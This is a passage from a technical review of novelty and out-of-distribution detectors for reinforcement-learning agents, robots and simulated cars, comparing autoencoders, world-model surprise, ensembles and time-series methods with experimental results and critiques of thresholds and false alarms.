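| Change | Successful episodes | Critical episodes | AUROC for detecting the change | Critical events detected in time | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – | – | – |
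| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere in place of the box | 56 | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

All five changes made the policy perform worse, as expected from premise 3, but by very different amounts. It is hard to guess which changes will be dangerous. In the Fraunhofer article's cube-stacking example, the robot could handle a larger cube but not a sphere. In this experiment, the policy did much better with the sphere.

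Task failure and harm did not always coincide. With the large box, 86 episodes failed but only 52 were critical. With the moving box, 56 failed and 68 were critical, so at least 12 episodes reached the target despite a dangerous drop.

Haider and colleagues compared the dynamics model with two other detectors. One measures the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded states, and the other is an LSTM that predicts several steps ahead. They first counted every step in a changed environment as unknown, and by that definition all three detectors did well, with an average AUROC of about 0.9.

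They then tested whether the alarms came in time to prevent harm. For each critical episode, they replayed the run and stopped the robot one step earlier each time, until the drop no longer happened. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came before the last step at which stopping would still have prevented the drop. On average, the detectors caught 52% to 65% of critical events in time, with false-alarm rates of 81% to 85%. The detectors had detected the changes but could not predict which episodes would become dangerous.

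The threshold probably caused some of these false alarms. Haider and colleagues set it so that 1% of normal steps would exceed it. Judging by the rewards, an episode can last about 50 steps. If the steps were independent, about 40% of entirely normal episodes of that length would have at least one alarm. A higher threshold would lower that percentage but delay some useful alarms.

The fallback, stopping the robot, also limits what an alarm can achieve. Stopping could have prevented 51 of the 52 critical events with the large box, but only 27 of the 68 with the moving box. Even a perfect detector would therefore have prevented only about 40% of the moving-box events.

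Haider and colleagues discuss several other definitions of "unknown". The strictest includes everything that did not occur in training. This allows strong guarantees about the agent's behaviour, but it means that any successful generalisation counts as a problem. Other definitions compare single states, whole sequences, dynamics or expected rewards, and each leads to a detector that misses different things. Detection based on the distance between states worked best for the box near the edge of the table, where it caught 92% of critical events in time. It caught only 10% with the heavy box, which looks normal until the robot tries to lift it.

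They conclude that OOD detection can contribute to a safety argument but does not accurately show whether a situation is dangerous. They did not run the detectors and the fallback together, so they could only estimate how many drops the combination would prevent.

### The control missing from the driving example

Every new object in the nine scenes of Maguire and colleagues stood in the car's path, so the scenes can't show whether the VAE's alarm signals novelty or danger. They don't test premise 3 either, because with collision avoidance switched off, the autopilot would have hit a familiar car too.

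The experiment needs new objects that are harmless. The simplest would be the same vending machine on the pavement, at about the same distance and covering about as many pixels. A new billboard would test another kind of harmless novelty. It also needs a familiar danger, such as an ordinary car stopped in the lane, with an autoencoder trained on streets that contain cars. The full comparison has four cells:

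| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Empty road | Ordinary car stopped in the lane |
| Unfamiliar | Vending machine on the pavement | Vending machine in the lane |

Maguire and colleagues tested only the dangerous unfamiliar case and used the empty road to set their thresholds. The alarm should go off more often in the right-hand column if it detects danger, and in the bottom row if it detects novelty.

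An unfamiliar machine on the pavement would probably trigger an alarm just as one in the lane would, because the pixel error takes no account of where in the image an object appears. The two positions would look very different only in the last few metres, as the machine in the lane fills the frame and the one on the pavement leaves it. The alarms came about 8 metres before the obstacle on average, when an object beside the road would probably still be visible.

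In the painted-line test by Cai and Koutsoukos, 36 of the 105 episodes with an alarm ended without a crash, which is some evidence that an unfamiliar image does not always mean danger.

A useful control would need more than the 20 runs per scene in the original tests at 20 km/h. Even if the alarm never triggered in 20 runs past a harmless object, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A false alarm could also create danger beside a harmless billboard, because it makes the system search for an emergency manoeuvre. To test premise 3 as well, the experimenters would have to replace the autopilot with a learned policy and record how often it fails in each cell.

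### When the false alarms may be worth it

A novelty detector doesn't require a list of possible harms or examples of them. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect labelled examples of every failure, and that producing such examples can endanger the robot and its surroundings. If a designer could list every hazard in advance, training the policy on them or building a detector for each would usually be better than using a novelty detector.

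With the large box, Haider and colleagues' dynamics model gave a timely alarm before 98% of the critical events, although it was trained only on normal episodes. It also raised alarms in almost all the harmless episodes, but stopping a robot arm may take only a few seconds, whereas a dropped load could injure someone.

The first thing to check is therefore how much harm a false alarm does. Under SelfOracle's changed conditions, the VAE raised about 2.5 false alarms for each alarm that came before a failure. If the response to an alarm always prevented the failure, it would be worthwhile whenever a failure did more harm than about 2.5 unnecessary responses. Slowing down on an empty road would easily meet this threshold, but an emergency stop in fast traffic might not, because it can cause a collision.

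False alarms in ordinary driving also matter. Suppose a car meets unusual conditions in one hour out of every 100. At SelfOracle's measured rates, the other 99 hours would produce about 5,500 false alarms at the looser threshold and about 240 at the stricter one. A human supervisor would probably start to ignore the alarm at the looser threshold, and might do so even at the stricter one.

The alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to help. In the robot experiment, the average time needed was 10 to 20 steps, depending on the change. A designer can measure this time by replaying failures in a simulator, as Haider and colleagues did, although unforeseen failures might need more time.

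High reconstruction error justifies intervening only if the policy fails enough more often on unfamiliar observations than on familiar ones. Designers can test this with a range of artificial changes, including harmless ones. Without such a test, they may replace a policy that handles the new situation well with a cruder fallback that handles it badly.

Römer and colleagues reduce alarms about harmless novelty with a monitor that raises an alarm only if the observations stay unfamiliar and the policy's possible actions stay widely scattered over a short period. They report that in five simulated and real environments it distinguished failures from harmless novelty better than existing methods. Their robots learned by imitation, and the method needs a policy whose spread of actions reflects its uncertainty. If the policy's possible actions on an unfamiliar image are wrong but similar to one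 another, this monitor would not raise an alarm, though a plain novelty detector might.

A novelty alarm doesn't help with dangers that look familiar. A car would still need a distance sensor and automatic braking for ordinary traffic, and the designer should judge the alarm by how many additional accidents it prevents.

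## Changes that a single image does not show

Suppose worn brakes slow a car at 3 m/s² instead of 6. From 20 km/h, the car now needs 5.1 metres to stop instead of 2.6. Every camera image during the stop still resembles images from normal driving, so an autoencoder reconstructs them all with its usual low error.

Other faults are equally hard to see in single images. If the steering jams slightly to the left, the camera shows the left side of the lane, where the car has often been. If the camera delivers its images half a second late, each one is a genuine image of the street, but at 20 km/h the car is 2.8 metres further on than the image shows.

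### Familiar images, unfamiliar transitions

To detect such faults, a monitor has to check what happened after each action. A transition consists of an observation $o$, the agent's action $a$, and the next observation $o'$. A transition is out of distribution if $o'$ would be improbable after $o$ and $a$ in the training environment, even if both observations are familiar. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes corrupted observations (such as the late images), faults in carrying out actions (the jammed steering) and changed dynamics (the worn brakes).

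The difference is often tiny from one frame to the next. After one frame, or 0.05 seconds, of braking, the car with worn brakes is only 4 millimetres ahead of where it should be. After 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, it is 96 centimetres ahead. The monitor also needs the car's speed, which a single image doesn't show, so it requires either a speed reading or a memory of earlier frames.

### An autoencoder for transitions

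*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) applies reconstruction error to transitions. It uses a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder both receive an extra input. Here that input is the previous state $s_1$, and the network reconstructs the next state $s_2$. The states in the experiments are short lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds, rather than images.

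The decoder already has $s_1$, so the code only needs to hold the information about $s_2$ that $s_1$ doesn't provide. The action is not a separate input, but the network trains on transitions produced by the finished policy $\Pi$, so it learns what usually follows $s_1$ under that policy. A next state that would be ordinary elsewhere should therefore have a high error if it rarely follows $s_1$. However, the encoder receives $s_2$ itself, so if the code is too large, the network may reproduce an abnormal $s_2$ quite well, as an ordinary autoencoder can.

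Prashant and colleagues use the term OOD execution for two kinds of situation. In state-based OOD execution, the agent reaches a state that it rarely met in training, or one where the outcome is largely random whatever it does. In environment-based OOD execution, the environment responds differently from the one in training. Their formal condition covers both:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim T_t(\cdot \mid s_1, \Pi(s_1))}[s] \neq s_2\Big) > \delta$$

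Here $T_t$ is the distribution of next states in training, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The condition holds if the actual next state is too likely to differ from the expected one. Read literally, the condition would hold for almost any system with continuous noise, because the next state would practically never exactly equal its expected value. The detector instead uses the size of the reconstruction error.

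### What the detection guarantee requires

To set the threshold, Prashant and colleagues use conformal prediction in an unusual way. They train five conditional VAEs, record their errors on normal transitions, and sort these errors from low to high. The threshold is the error a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. The detector flags a new transition if all five of its errors reach the threshold. Prashant and colleagues say this guarantees that the detector catches a fraction $1-\delta$ of OOD transitions.

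With $\delta = 0.05$, 95% of the normal errors exceed the threshold. If errors on abnormal transitions tend to be at least as high as those on normal ones, a single network would catch at least 95% of the abnormal transitions. But the calibration data contain no abnormal transitions, so they can't be used to test this assumption. The same network would also raise an alarm on 95% of normal transitions.

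Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. To reduce false alarms, they use five networks and require all five errors to exceed the threshold. If the errors were independent, this would still happen on 77% of normal transitions. The requirement also makes it easier to miss an abnormal transition, so the 95% detection rate no longer follows even if the assumption is true.

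The AUROC results don't depend on this threshold. Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated control tasks, with 1,000 unaltered episodes of each, 500 with altered physical parameters such as gravity or mass, and 500 with random disturbances to the actions. The table compares it with PEDM, which predicts the next state with an ensemble of dynamics models, and DEXTER, which looks for unusual features in the time series:

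| Task | Altered parameters: conditional VAE | PEDM | DEXTER | Disturbed actions: conditional VAE | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.581 | 0.809 | 0.663 | 0.733 |
| Ant | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.512 | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.829 |
| Pendulum | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.579 | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.814 |
| CartPole | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.779 |

The conditional VAE did best on all four tasks when results were averaged over the two kinds of change, but DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions on three of them. The altered parameters were set randomly, so some were probably too close to their training values for any detector to recognise easily.

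In unaltered environments, the conditional VAE distinguished rarely visited states with random outcomes from common, predictable ones with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94. Prashant and colleagues also found that reconstructing the state two steps after $s_1$ made detection more accurate but slower. The gain in accuracy fits the braking example, in which the gap grows with time.

### Using the agent's own world model

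Some agents already have a network that predicts what will happen next. DreamerV3, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains a world model on the agent's experience and then trains the policy mostly on runs that the world model generates. Designers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach (2025) keep it running as a monitor in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*.

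At each time step, the world model encodes the current observation, combines it with a memory of earlier ones, and predicts the next 16 steps, including the agent's own actions. Once those steps have passed, the monitor compares the predictions with what happened:

$$e_{\text{obs},t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|, \qquad e_{\text{rew},t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{r}_{t+i} - r_{t+i}\right|$$

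Here $n = 16$, $x$ is the observation, $r$ is the reward, and a hat marks a prediction. Each error is complete only after 16 steps, and a fault that begins near the end of those steps affects only the last few terms of the sum.

Domberg and Schildbach tested this on several robots. A simulated two-legged walker began to fall repeatedly when they increased gravity by 50%, and the observation error rose with each fall. They also trained an agent to land a spacecraft using only images. When a sudden force pushed the craft up and to the right, the world model still predicted a descent, and the difference between the predicted and actual images showed where the unexpected movement was.

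In a test outside simulation, a 600-gram quadcopter flew around a one-metre square and was hit with a broomstick. In the matching simulation, the reconstruction error was below 0.25 in normal flight and rose above 0.5 when a force struck the craft. Errors were larger throughout the real flight because the simulator did not match the quadcopter exactly, but the blow still produced a clear peak.

The robot-arm experiment shows a problem with using a single threshold. While the arm was holding a ball in place, Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of its elbow, and the error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But the error had already peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball normally, so a threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm then would have missed the fault. The reward error rose sharply after the change and might have revealed it. These demonstrations use individual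 runs and don't include false-alarm rates, and Domberg and Schildbach say some changes could not be distinguished from noise in the average error.

### Robots that retrain after an alarm

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, use the same two errors to decide when to retrain. They predict 15 steps ahead and average the observation error over all state variables. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the world model and policy start learning from new experience.

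- **Simulated walker:** After the experimenters halved the gear ratio of a random joint, most measures approached their earlier values within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. The results are averages over ten runs.
- **Simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot:** The experimenters cut the speed of the three actuators in one hind leg to a third. Walking stabilised after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, on average over nine runs. In another run, it never stabilised.
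- **Real model car at 1:10 scale:** The observation error surged when they moved the agent from a simulator to the car, and the reward fell soon after. The car drove jerkily and crashed, but its behaviour stabilised after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes. It took about 40,000 steps to earn as much reward as in the simulator.

They then put socks on the model car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error hardly changed. The error in predicting how fast the car was turning peaked clearly, but averaging probably hid this. If a state has 20 variables, each with an error of 1, and one error rises to 5, the average rises only to 1.2. Similarly, a small obstacle barely raises the pixel error.

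Comparing each error with a recent average could also miss brakes that wear out over months, just as it could miss slowly thickening fog.

### A threshold that the model computes

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid choosing a threshold by hand. Their method uses the code $z_t$ that the world model computes from the current image $x_t$ and its memory $h_t$ of earlier images and actions. The model can also predict the code from the memory alone, from the image with an empty memory $h_0$, or from the empty memory alone. The alarm goes off when

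$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big] > D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)\big].$$

The left side, called Bayesian surprise, measures how much the new image changes the prediction from memory. The right side, the limit, measures how much better the image alone predicts the code than an empty memory does. In normal operation, the prediction from memory might be 2 units from the full code, the prediction from the image alone 4 units, and the prediction from an empty memory 30 units. The limit is then 30 − 4 = 26, far above the surprise of 2. If the environment changes and these distances become 35, 20 and 30, the limit drops to 30 − 20 = 10, and the alarm goes off because the surprise of 35 exceeds it.

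The table shows some of the results, together with those of a simpler method that compares the image the model draws from its prediction with the image it draws after receiving the real one. The experimenters tuned that method's threshold for each environment. Delays are in time steps:

| Change | AUROC of the bound | Delay | AUROC of the pixel comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (small maze): movements reversed | 0.991 | 0.01 or less | 0.962 | 0.105 |
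| MiniGrid: lava around the goal | 0.732 | 0.11 | 0.765 | 0.17 |
| Atari Seaquest: gravity increases | 0.949 | 45.8 | 0.882 | 24.1 |
| Atari Boxing: one arm disabled | 0.708 | 52.6 | 0.605 | 22.5 |
| DeepMind Control walker: much more friction | 0.99 or more | 5.9 | 0.962 | 2.0 |
| DeepMind Control quadruped: much stiffer joints | 0.507 | 112.9 | 0.415 | 52.9 |

The bound detected reversed movements in the maze almost immediately, although each image looks ordinary. It did no better than chance at detecting the quadruped's stiff joints, the change that most resembles a worn part. The robot may have moved much as before, leaving little to detect.

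The false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment. RIQN, an earlier ensemble-based detector, had rates of 17% to 43% on the Atari games. If these rates are per frame, even 1% would mean a false alarm every five seconds on average with a camera that takes 20 images a second. Zollicoffer and colleagues caution that the bound is not a strict guarantee, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a true distance and the bound can fail without any novelty.

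### Ignoring a faulty sensor

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian surprise to decide which sensors to ignore. The agent computes the surprise for each sensor separately, then switches sensors off one at a time, starting with the most surprising. It acts on the combination with the lowest surprise. With seven sensors, this takes about 14 evaluations, whereas testing every combination would take 128. During training, sensors drop out at random so the world model learns to work without them.

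They tested the method in CARLA with up to five faulty sensors, including a camera that kept repeating old frames. Every agent's score fell with this fault, but the agent that used surprise kept a positive score. A repeated frame is familiar by itself, but it doesn't match the changed view that the world model predicts. A steady delay may be harder to detect, since the images would still change smoothly and would be clearly wrong only when the car brakes or turns.

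For agents with a single camera, Zollicoffer and colleagues use the reconstruction error of each image without using earlier images. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent ignores the image and acts on the world model's prediction. They tested this with noise, glare and other visible damage, but not with delayed frames. The score could not detect a delay because every frame is still a genuine image.

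In one comparison, 75% of the frames were corrupted, and either Bayesian surprise or a trained classifier was used to decide which to reject. The classifier had learned to recognise random pixel noise. On that kind of noise, the agent scored 572 with the classifier and 242 with surprise. When brightness and contrast fluctuated instead, the agent scored −466 with the classifier and 72 with surprise. The scores vary widely between runs, but surprise seems less dependent on knowing the fault in advance.

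A real event can also be surprising. If a child runs into the road and only one camera has a clear view, the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise may be the one that excludes that camera. The method therefore suits sensor faults, but it requires another way to tell them from sudden changes in the world.

### Whether the world model and the policy fail together

Domberg and Schildbach assume that the policy is unprepared wherever the world model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data. This assumption is more plausible for a world model than for a separate autoencoder, because DreamerV3's policy takes the world model's internal state as input and learned from runs generated by that model. Errors in the model can therefore lead directly to bad actions.

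Zollicoffer and colleagues compared surprise with the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. They found only a weak relationship at every stage of training, whether or not the detector flagged novelty. Domberg and Schildbach's 2026 paper describes the policy as "not confident" where the world model errs, and the weak relationship counts against that description. But it doesn't show that the policy acts well there, because a policy can strongly favor a bad action.

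The robots' actual performance is more useful evidence, but it is mixed. In the move from the simulator to the car, the prediction error and the reward changed together. With socks on the wheels, the reward fell while the average error hardly changed. Some damaged walkers kept walking almost normally, so a change in the dynamics does not always make the policy fail. The real quadcopter also climbed more slowly than predicted throughout its flight but could still fly the course.

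A narrow policy can leave gaps in the world model that are unrelated to danger. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it always went through a door from left to right, then disabled the goal. The detector mostly reacted to the unfamiliar view back through the door instead of the broken goal, with an accuracy of 0.49. When they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91.

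The training data can also contain too few kinds of action. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, trained world models on drives without collisions. Near obstacles, these drives included only actions that avoided a crash, and the models learned to predict nearly the same result for different actions. Suppose a change in steering moves the true next state by 1 unit, but the prediction by only 0.1. If the prediction was accurate before the change, the new prediction is wrong by at least 0.9 but still looks like an ordinary state.

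A monitor that compares prediction with outcome would detect this error, but only after the car has acted. A monitor that checks whether a planned action's predicted result looks familiar could miss the error. Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to respond more strongly to actions. In 200 simulated trials, they used a familiarity score to reject risky actions from a random controller. The share of runs without a collision rose from 60% to 80% when the score measured distance to the nearest training examples.

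Accurate predictions don't guarantee safety. A world model trained on many crashes may predict them well, so its prediction error can stay low while the policy drives into a wall. Domberg and Schildbach caution that prediction error is not a direct measure of safety and needs further interpretation for each task.

### Events that no model can predict

Randomness can cause large prediction errors in familiar situations, even with unlimited training data. Suppose oncoming cars at a junction turn left or right equally often and end up 2 metres to either side of the middle. A model that predicts the middle is always off by 2 metres. One that guesses a side is right half the time and off by 4 metres otherwise, so its error also averages 2 metres. The junction is familiar, and a good policy may just wait until the other car has turned. Prashant and colleagues deliberately count highly random states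 as OOD, but an alarm at this junction would not indicate a gap in training.

Bayesian surprise handles this better if the world model has learned the probabilities. When the model gives each turn a probability of one half, either outcome produces a surprise of $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. An outcome with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 produces a surprise of about 6.9.

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) uses another correction, dividing the prediction error by the standard deviation that the model predicts. At the junction, an error of 2 metres with a predicted standard deviation of 2 metres gives a score of 1. For the worn brakes, an error of 0.96 metres with a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 metres gives 9.6. The correction depends on the model predicting a large standard deviation only where events are random. If the model also predicts a large one because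 a situation is unfamiliar, the division lowers the score for a situation that should be flagged.

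## How the signal compares with other uncertainty estimates

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data would reduce. For example, more training on snow would reduce a driving agent's uncertainty on a snowy road, but more data would not reveal which way another car will turn at a junction. Several methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, and their estimates can be used instead of reconstruction error to flag unfamiliar situations, as can scores based on density, dynamics or recent history.

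### What each estimate measures

To measure ensemble disagreement, a designer trains several networks on the same task, each from different random starting weights or on a different random sample of the data. Training makes their outputs similar on familiar inputs, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. The disagreement among $M$ networks with outputs $f_m(o)$ and average $\bar f(o)$ is the variance

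$$D(o) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(f_m(o) - \bar f(o)\right)^2 .$$

If five networks steer by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees on a familiar road, the variance is 0.4. If they steer by −10, 0, 4, 6 and 15 degrees on a snowy road, the variance is 66.4. At the junction, networks that predict the other car's position would all learn to predict the middle, so they would agree even though the prediction is always off by 2 metres.

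Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar variance from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and designers normally disable it after training. Here they leave it on and run the same image through the network $T$ times, with a different random pattern $d_t$ of disabled units each time:

$$D(o) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_{d_t}(o) - \bar f(o)\right)^2$$

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

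$$H(o) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,\log \pi(a \mid o)$$

Another uncertainty estimate is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is about 0.52 for probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when three actions are equally likely. Entropy takes almost no computation, but it may be high only because two actions are equally good. For continuous actions with a fixed spread, it is the same for every image. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, mention an earlier entropy-based detector. That detector was tested only on a grid maze with a changed layout and a lunar lander with a moved landing platform.

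Density and distance scores measure how close an input is to the normal data. The Mahalanobis distance does this with a single mean and covariance. Kernel density estimation instead places a small bump $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of $n$ normal examples and averages the heights of the bumps at the new input $x$:

$$z(x) = -\log\frac{K_h(x-x_1)+\dots+K_h(x-x_n)}{n}$$

This works poorly when the number of entries $d$ is large, so for images a designer would apply it to a short code or to features from inside the policy network.

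A probabilistic dynamics ensemble tests whether the environment responded to an action as expected. In Haider and colleagues' version, called PEDM, five networks each take the current state and action and output a mean and a spread for every number in the next state. The detector draws 200 candidate next states from each network and compares them with the actual next state $s'$. The score is the smallest difference:

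$$z = \min_{m,k}\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\hat{s}^{(m,k)}_i - s'_i\right)^2$$

Taking the minimum largely solves the problem at the junction. If the networks predict the middle with a spread of 2 metres, some of the 1,000 candidates will fall very close to the car whichever way it turns, so the score will be near zero. Haider and colleagues note that with enough candidates the minimum would approach zero for abnormal transitions too, although this did not happen with 200 per network.

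Time-series features describe how a sensor reading has behaved recently. One example is the correlation of a reading $x_t$ with its own previous value:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{W}(x_t-\bar x)(x_{t-1}-\bar x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{W}(x_t-\bar x)^2}$$

The readings 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, −1, −1 have the same mean and variance, but their lag-1 autocorrelation $\rho$ is −0.75 for the first sequence and 0.25 for the second. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduces DEXTER, a detector that computes hundreds of such features over the last 10 steps. It scores them with isolation forests, which split the normal data at random values until each point is alone. An unusual point usually takes fewer splits to isolate.

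| Estimate | What the designer needs | When a score is available |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | One autoencoder and normal images | Before the agent acts |
| Disagreement about the action | Several networks that choose actions | Before the agent acts |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A policy network with dropout layers, run many times per image | Before the agent acts |
| Policy entropy | The policy's action probabilities | Before the agent acts |
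| Density or distance | Normal data, preferably as short feature vectors | Before the agent acts |
| Dynamics-ensemble error | Several dynamics networks and a record of actions | After the next observation |
| Time-series features | A window of recent observations | Once enough of the window is abnormal |

Disagreement about actions is harder to use in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning. Networks that imitate the same human learn similar steering angles for each image. But a decision task can have many equally good policies, as Haider and colleagues point out. Two agents trained by trial and error might pass an obstacle on different sides, and so disagree on a familiar image. A designer could avoid this by training several networks to imitate the finished policy.

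### Dropout and ensembles on driving images

Grewal and colleagues made the most relevant comparison for camera images. They tested ensembles and dropout against SelfOracle's VAE in the Udacity driving simulator, although with networks that had learned to steer by imitation. The networks trained on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. In the test set, cars left the road 265 times. Some of these failures happened in extreme or moderate weather, and others in sunshine because the driving network was faulty.

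Grewal and colleagues combine precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of failures detected) into one score,

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9P + R},$$

which gives recall more weight. A detector with a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% scores 91%, and one with the two figures swapped scores 53%. These are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure, in percent:

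| Method | $F_3$, extreme weather | $F_3$, moderate weather | $F_3$, faulty networks | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 78 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 79 | 96 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 96 | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 37 | 92 |
| SelfOracle's VAE | 92 | 76 | 57 | 60 | 79 |

SelfOracle's VAE beat the ensembles of 5 and 10 models in extreme weather, although the paper claims that ensembles outperform SelfOracle under all conditions. Dropout was no better than the VAE overall and raised many more false alarms.

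The VAE did worst on failures caused by faulty driving networks. It detected 82% of them one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, compared with 100% and 87% for the ensemble of 10, probably because the images looked normal until the car was close to leaving the road.

Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles and appear to have run them on existing recordings of other networks' drives. If so, the disagreement came from healthy networks processing recordings of a faulty network's drive, and access to the driving network's own uncertainty would not explain why the ensemble did better. The ensemble would be an external monitor, like the autoencoder, but one that responds to what matters for steering.

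The comparison also favours the newer methods somewhat. Grewal and colleagues tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles and reported the best three of each, but don't mention using a separate set of failures to choose them. They tested SelfOracle only in the configuration its own paper recommended, with a code of just two entries. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether its false alarms come from normal or abnormal driving, which makes the precision figures hard to interpret.

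Small ensembles were fast enough to use. On an ordinary processor, an ensemble of 5 took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of 50 took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for the VAE. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128, which is nearly all of the 50 milliseconds between frames in the driving example.

The memory figures are less informative. SelfOracle used 27.6 gigabytes, while 50 driving networks used 1.37 gigabytes. The gap must be largely due to the implementation, since the 4.3 million parameters of Ha and Schmidhuber's racing VAE would fit into about 17 megabytes.

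### Earlier tests on reinforcement-learning agents

The older reinforcement-learning studies mostly use short lists of numbers as input instead of images, and none of those described here includes an autoencoder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, an early example by Lütjens, Everett and How, combined dropout with an ensemble to predict collisions with pedestrians. In a simple test, the networks were trained only with obstacles on the agent's right. When an obstacle appeared on the left, some predictions were wrong, but their variance was high in that direction. In a larger simulation, 100 passes took 32 milliseconds on a modest cloud computer.

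Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro published a benchmark in 2021 that included images. According to *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark changes gravity in two balancing tasks and corrupts the screen in Pong with noise or motion blur. Haider and colleagues say Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro evaluated an existing detector based on action uncertainty and did not introduce a new one.

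Haider and colleagues tested their dynamics ensemble on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), running (HalfCheetah), pushing an object (Pusher) and reaching for a target (Reacher). They recorded 50 normal episodes of a trained agent in each task. Then, starting at a random time in each episode, they changed the body mass, applied an outside force, or altered the agent's actions in one of three ways.

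For severe changes, the dynamics ensemble had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.96. The distance to the nearest recorded transitions, including actions, also worked well on HalfCheetah (0.93) and Pusher (0.81), but reached only 0.65 on Cartpole, where the policy corrected the disturbance so well that the states stayed similar to the recorded ones. For minor changes of about 1%, the dynamics ensemble was close to chance, at 0.47 to 0.58. These changes hardly affected the agent's reward, so missing them would usually be acceptable.

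Nasvytis and colleagues argued that such tests leave out faults that persist from one step to the next. Dust on a lens, for example, distorts a whole series of images in the same way. They added random noise throughout each run and trained the policy with it. Partway through, the noise kept its strength, but each value began to depend on an earlier one:

$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t \quad\text{or}\quad Y_t = \phi Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

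When the observations contained only this noise, DEXTER scored an AUROC of 0.89 for dependence on the previous step and 0.83 for dependence on the step before that. The dynamics ensemble scored 0.51 and 0.50.

Aljaafari and colleagues then reduced the hundreds of features to two, the average over the last $w$ steps and the similarity of the latest value to the others,

$$k = s \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right),$$

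where $s$ and $\sigma$ are adjustable constants. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the dynamics ensemble and 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than the dynamics ensemble in 23 of 24 settings with correlated noise, but a lower one on four of the five severe changes to Reacher. Some of the results were:

| Change | Dynamics ensemble | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
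| Reacher: severe change in the size of actions | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Reacher: severe outside force | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Reacher: strong sensor noise, linked to the previous step | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Reacher: strong sensor noise, linked to two steps before | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Cartpole: strong sensor noise, linked to the previous step | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

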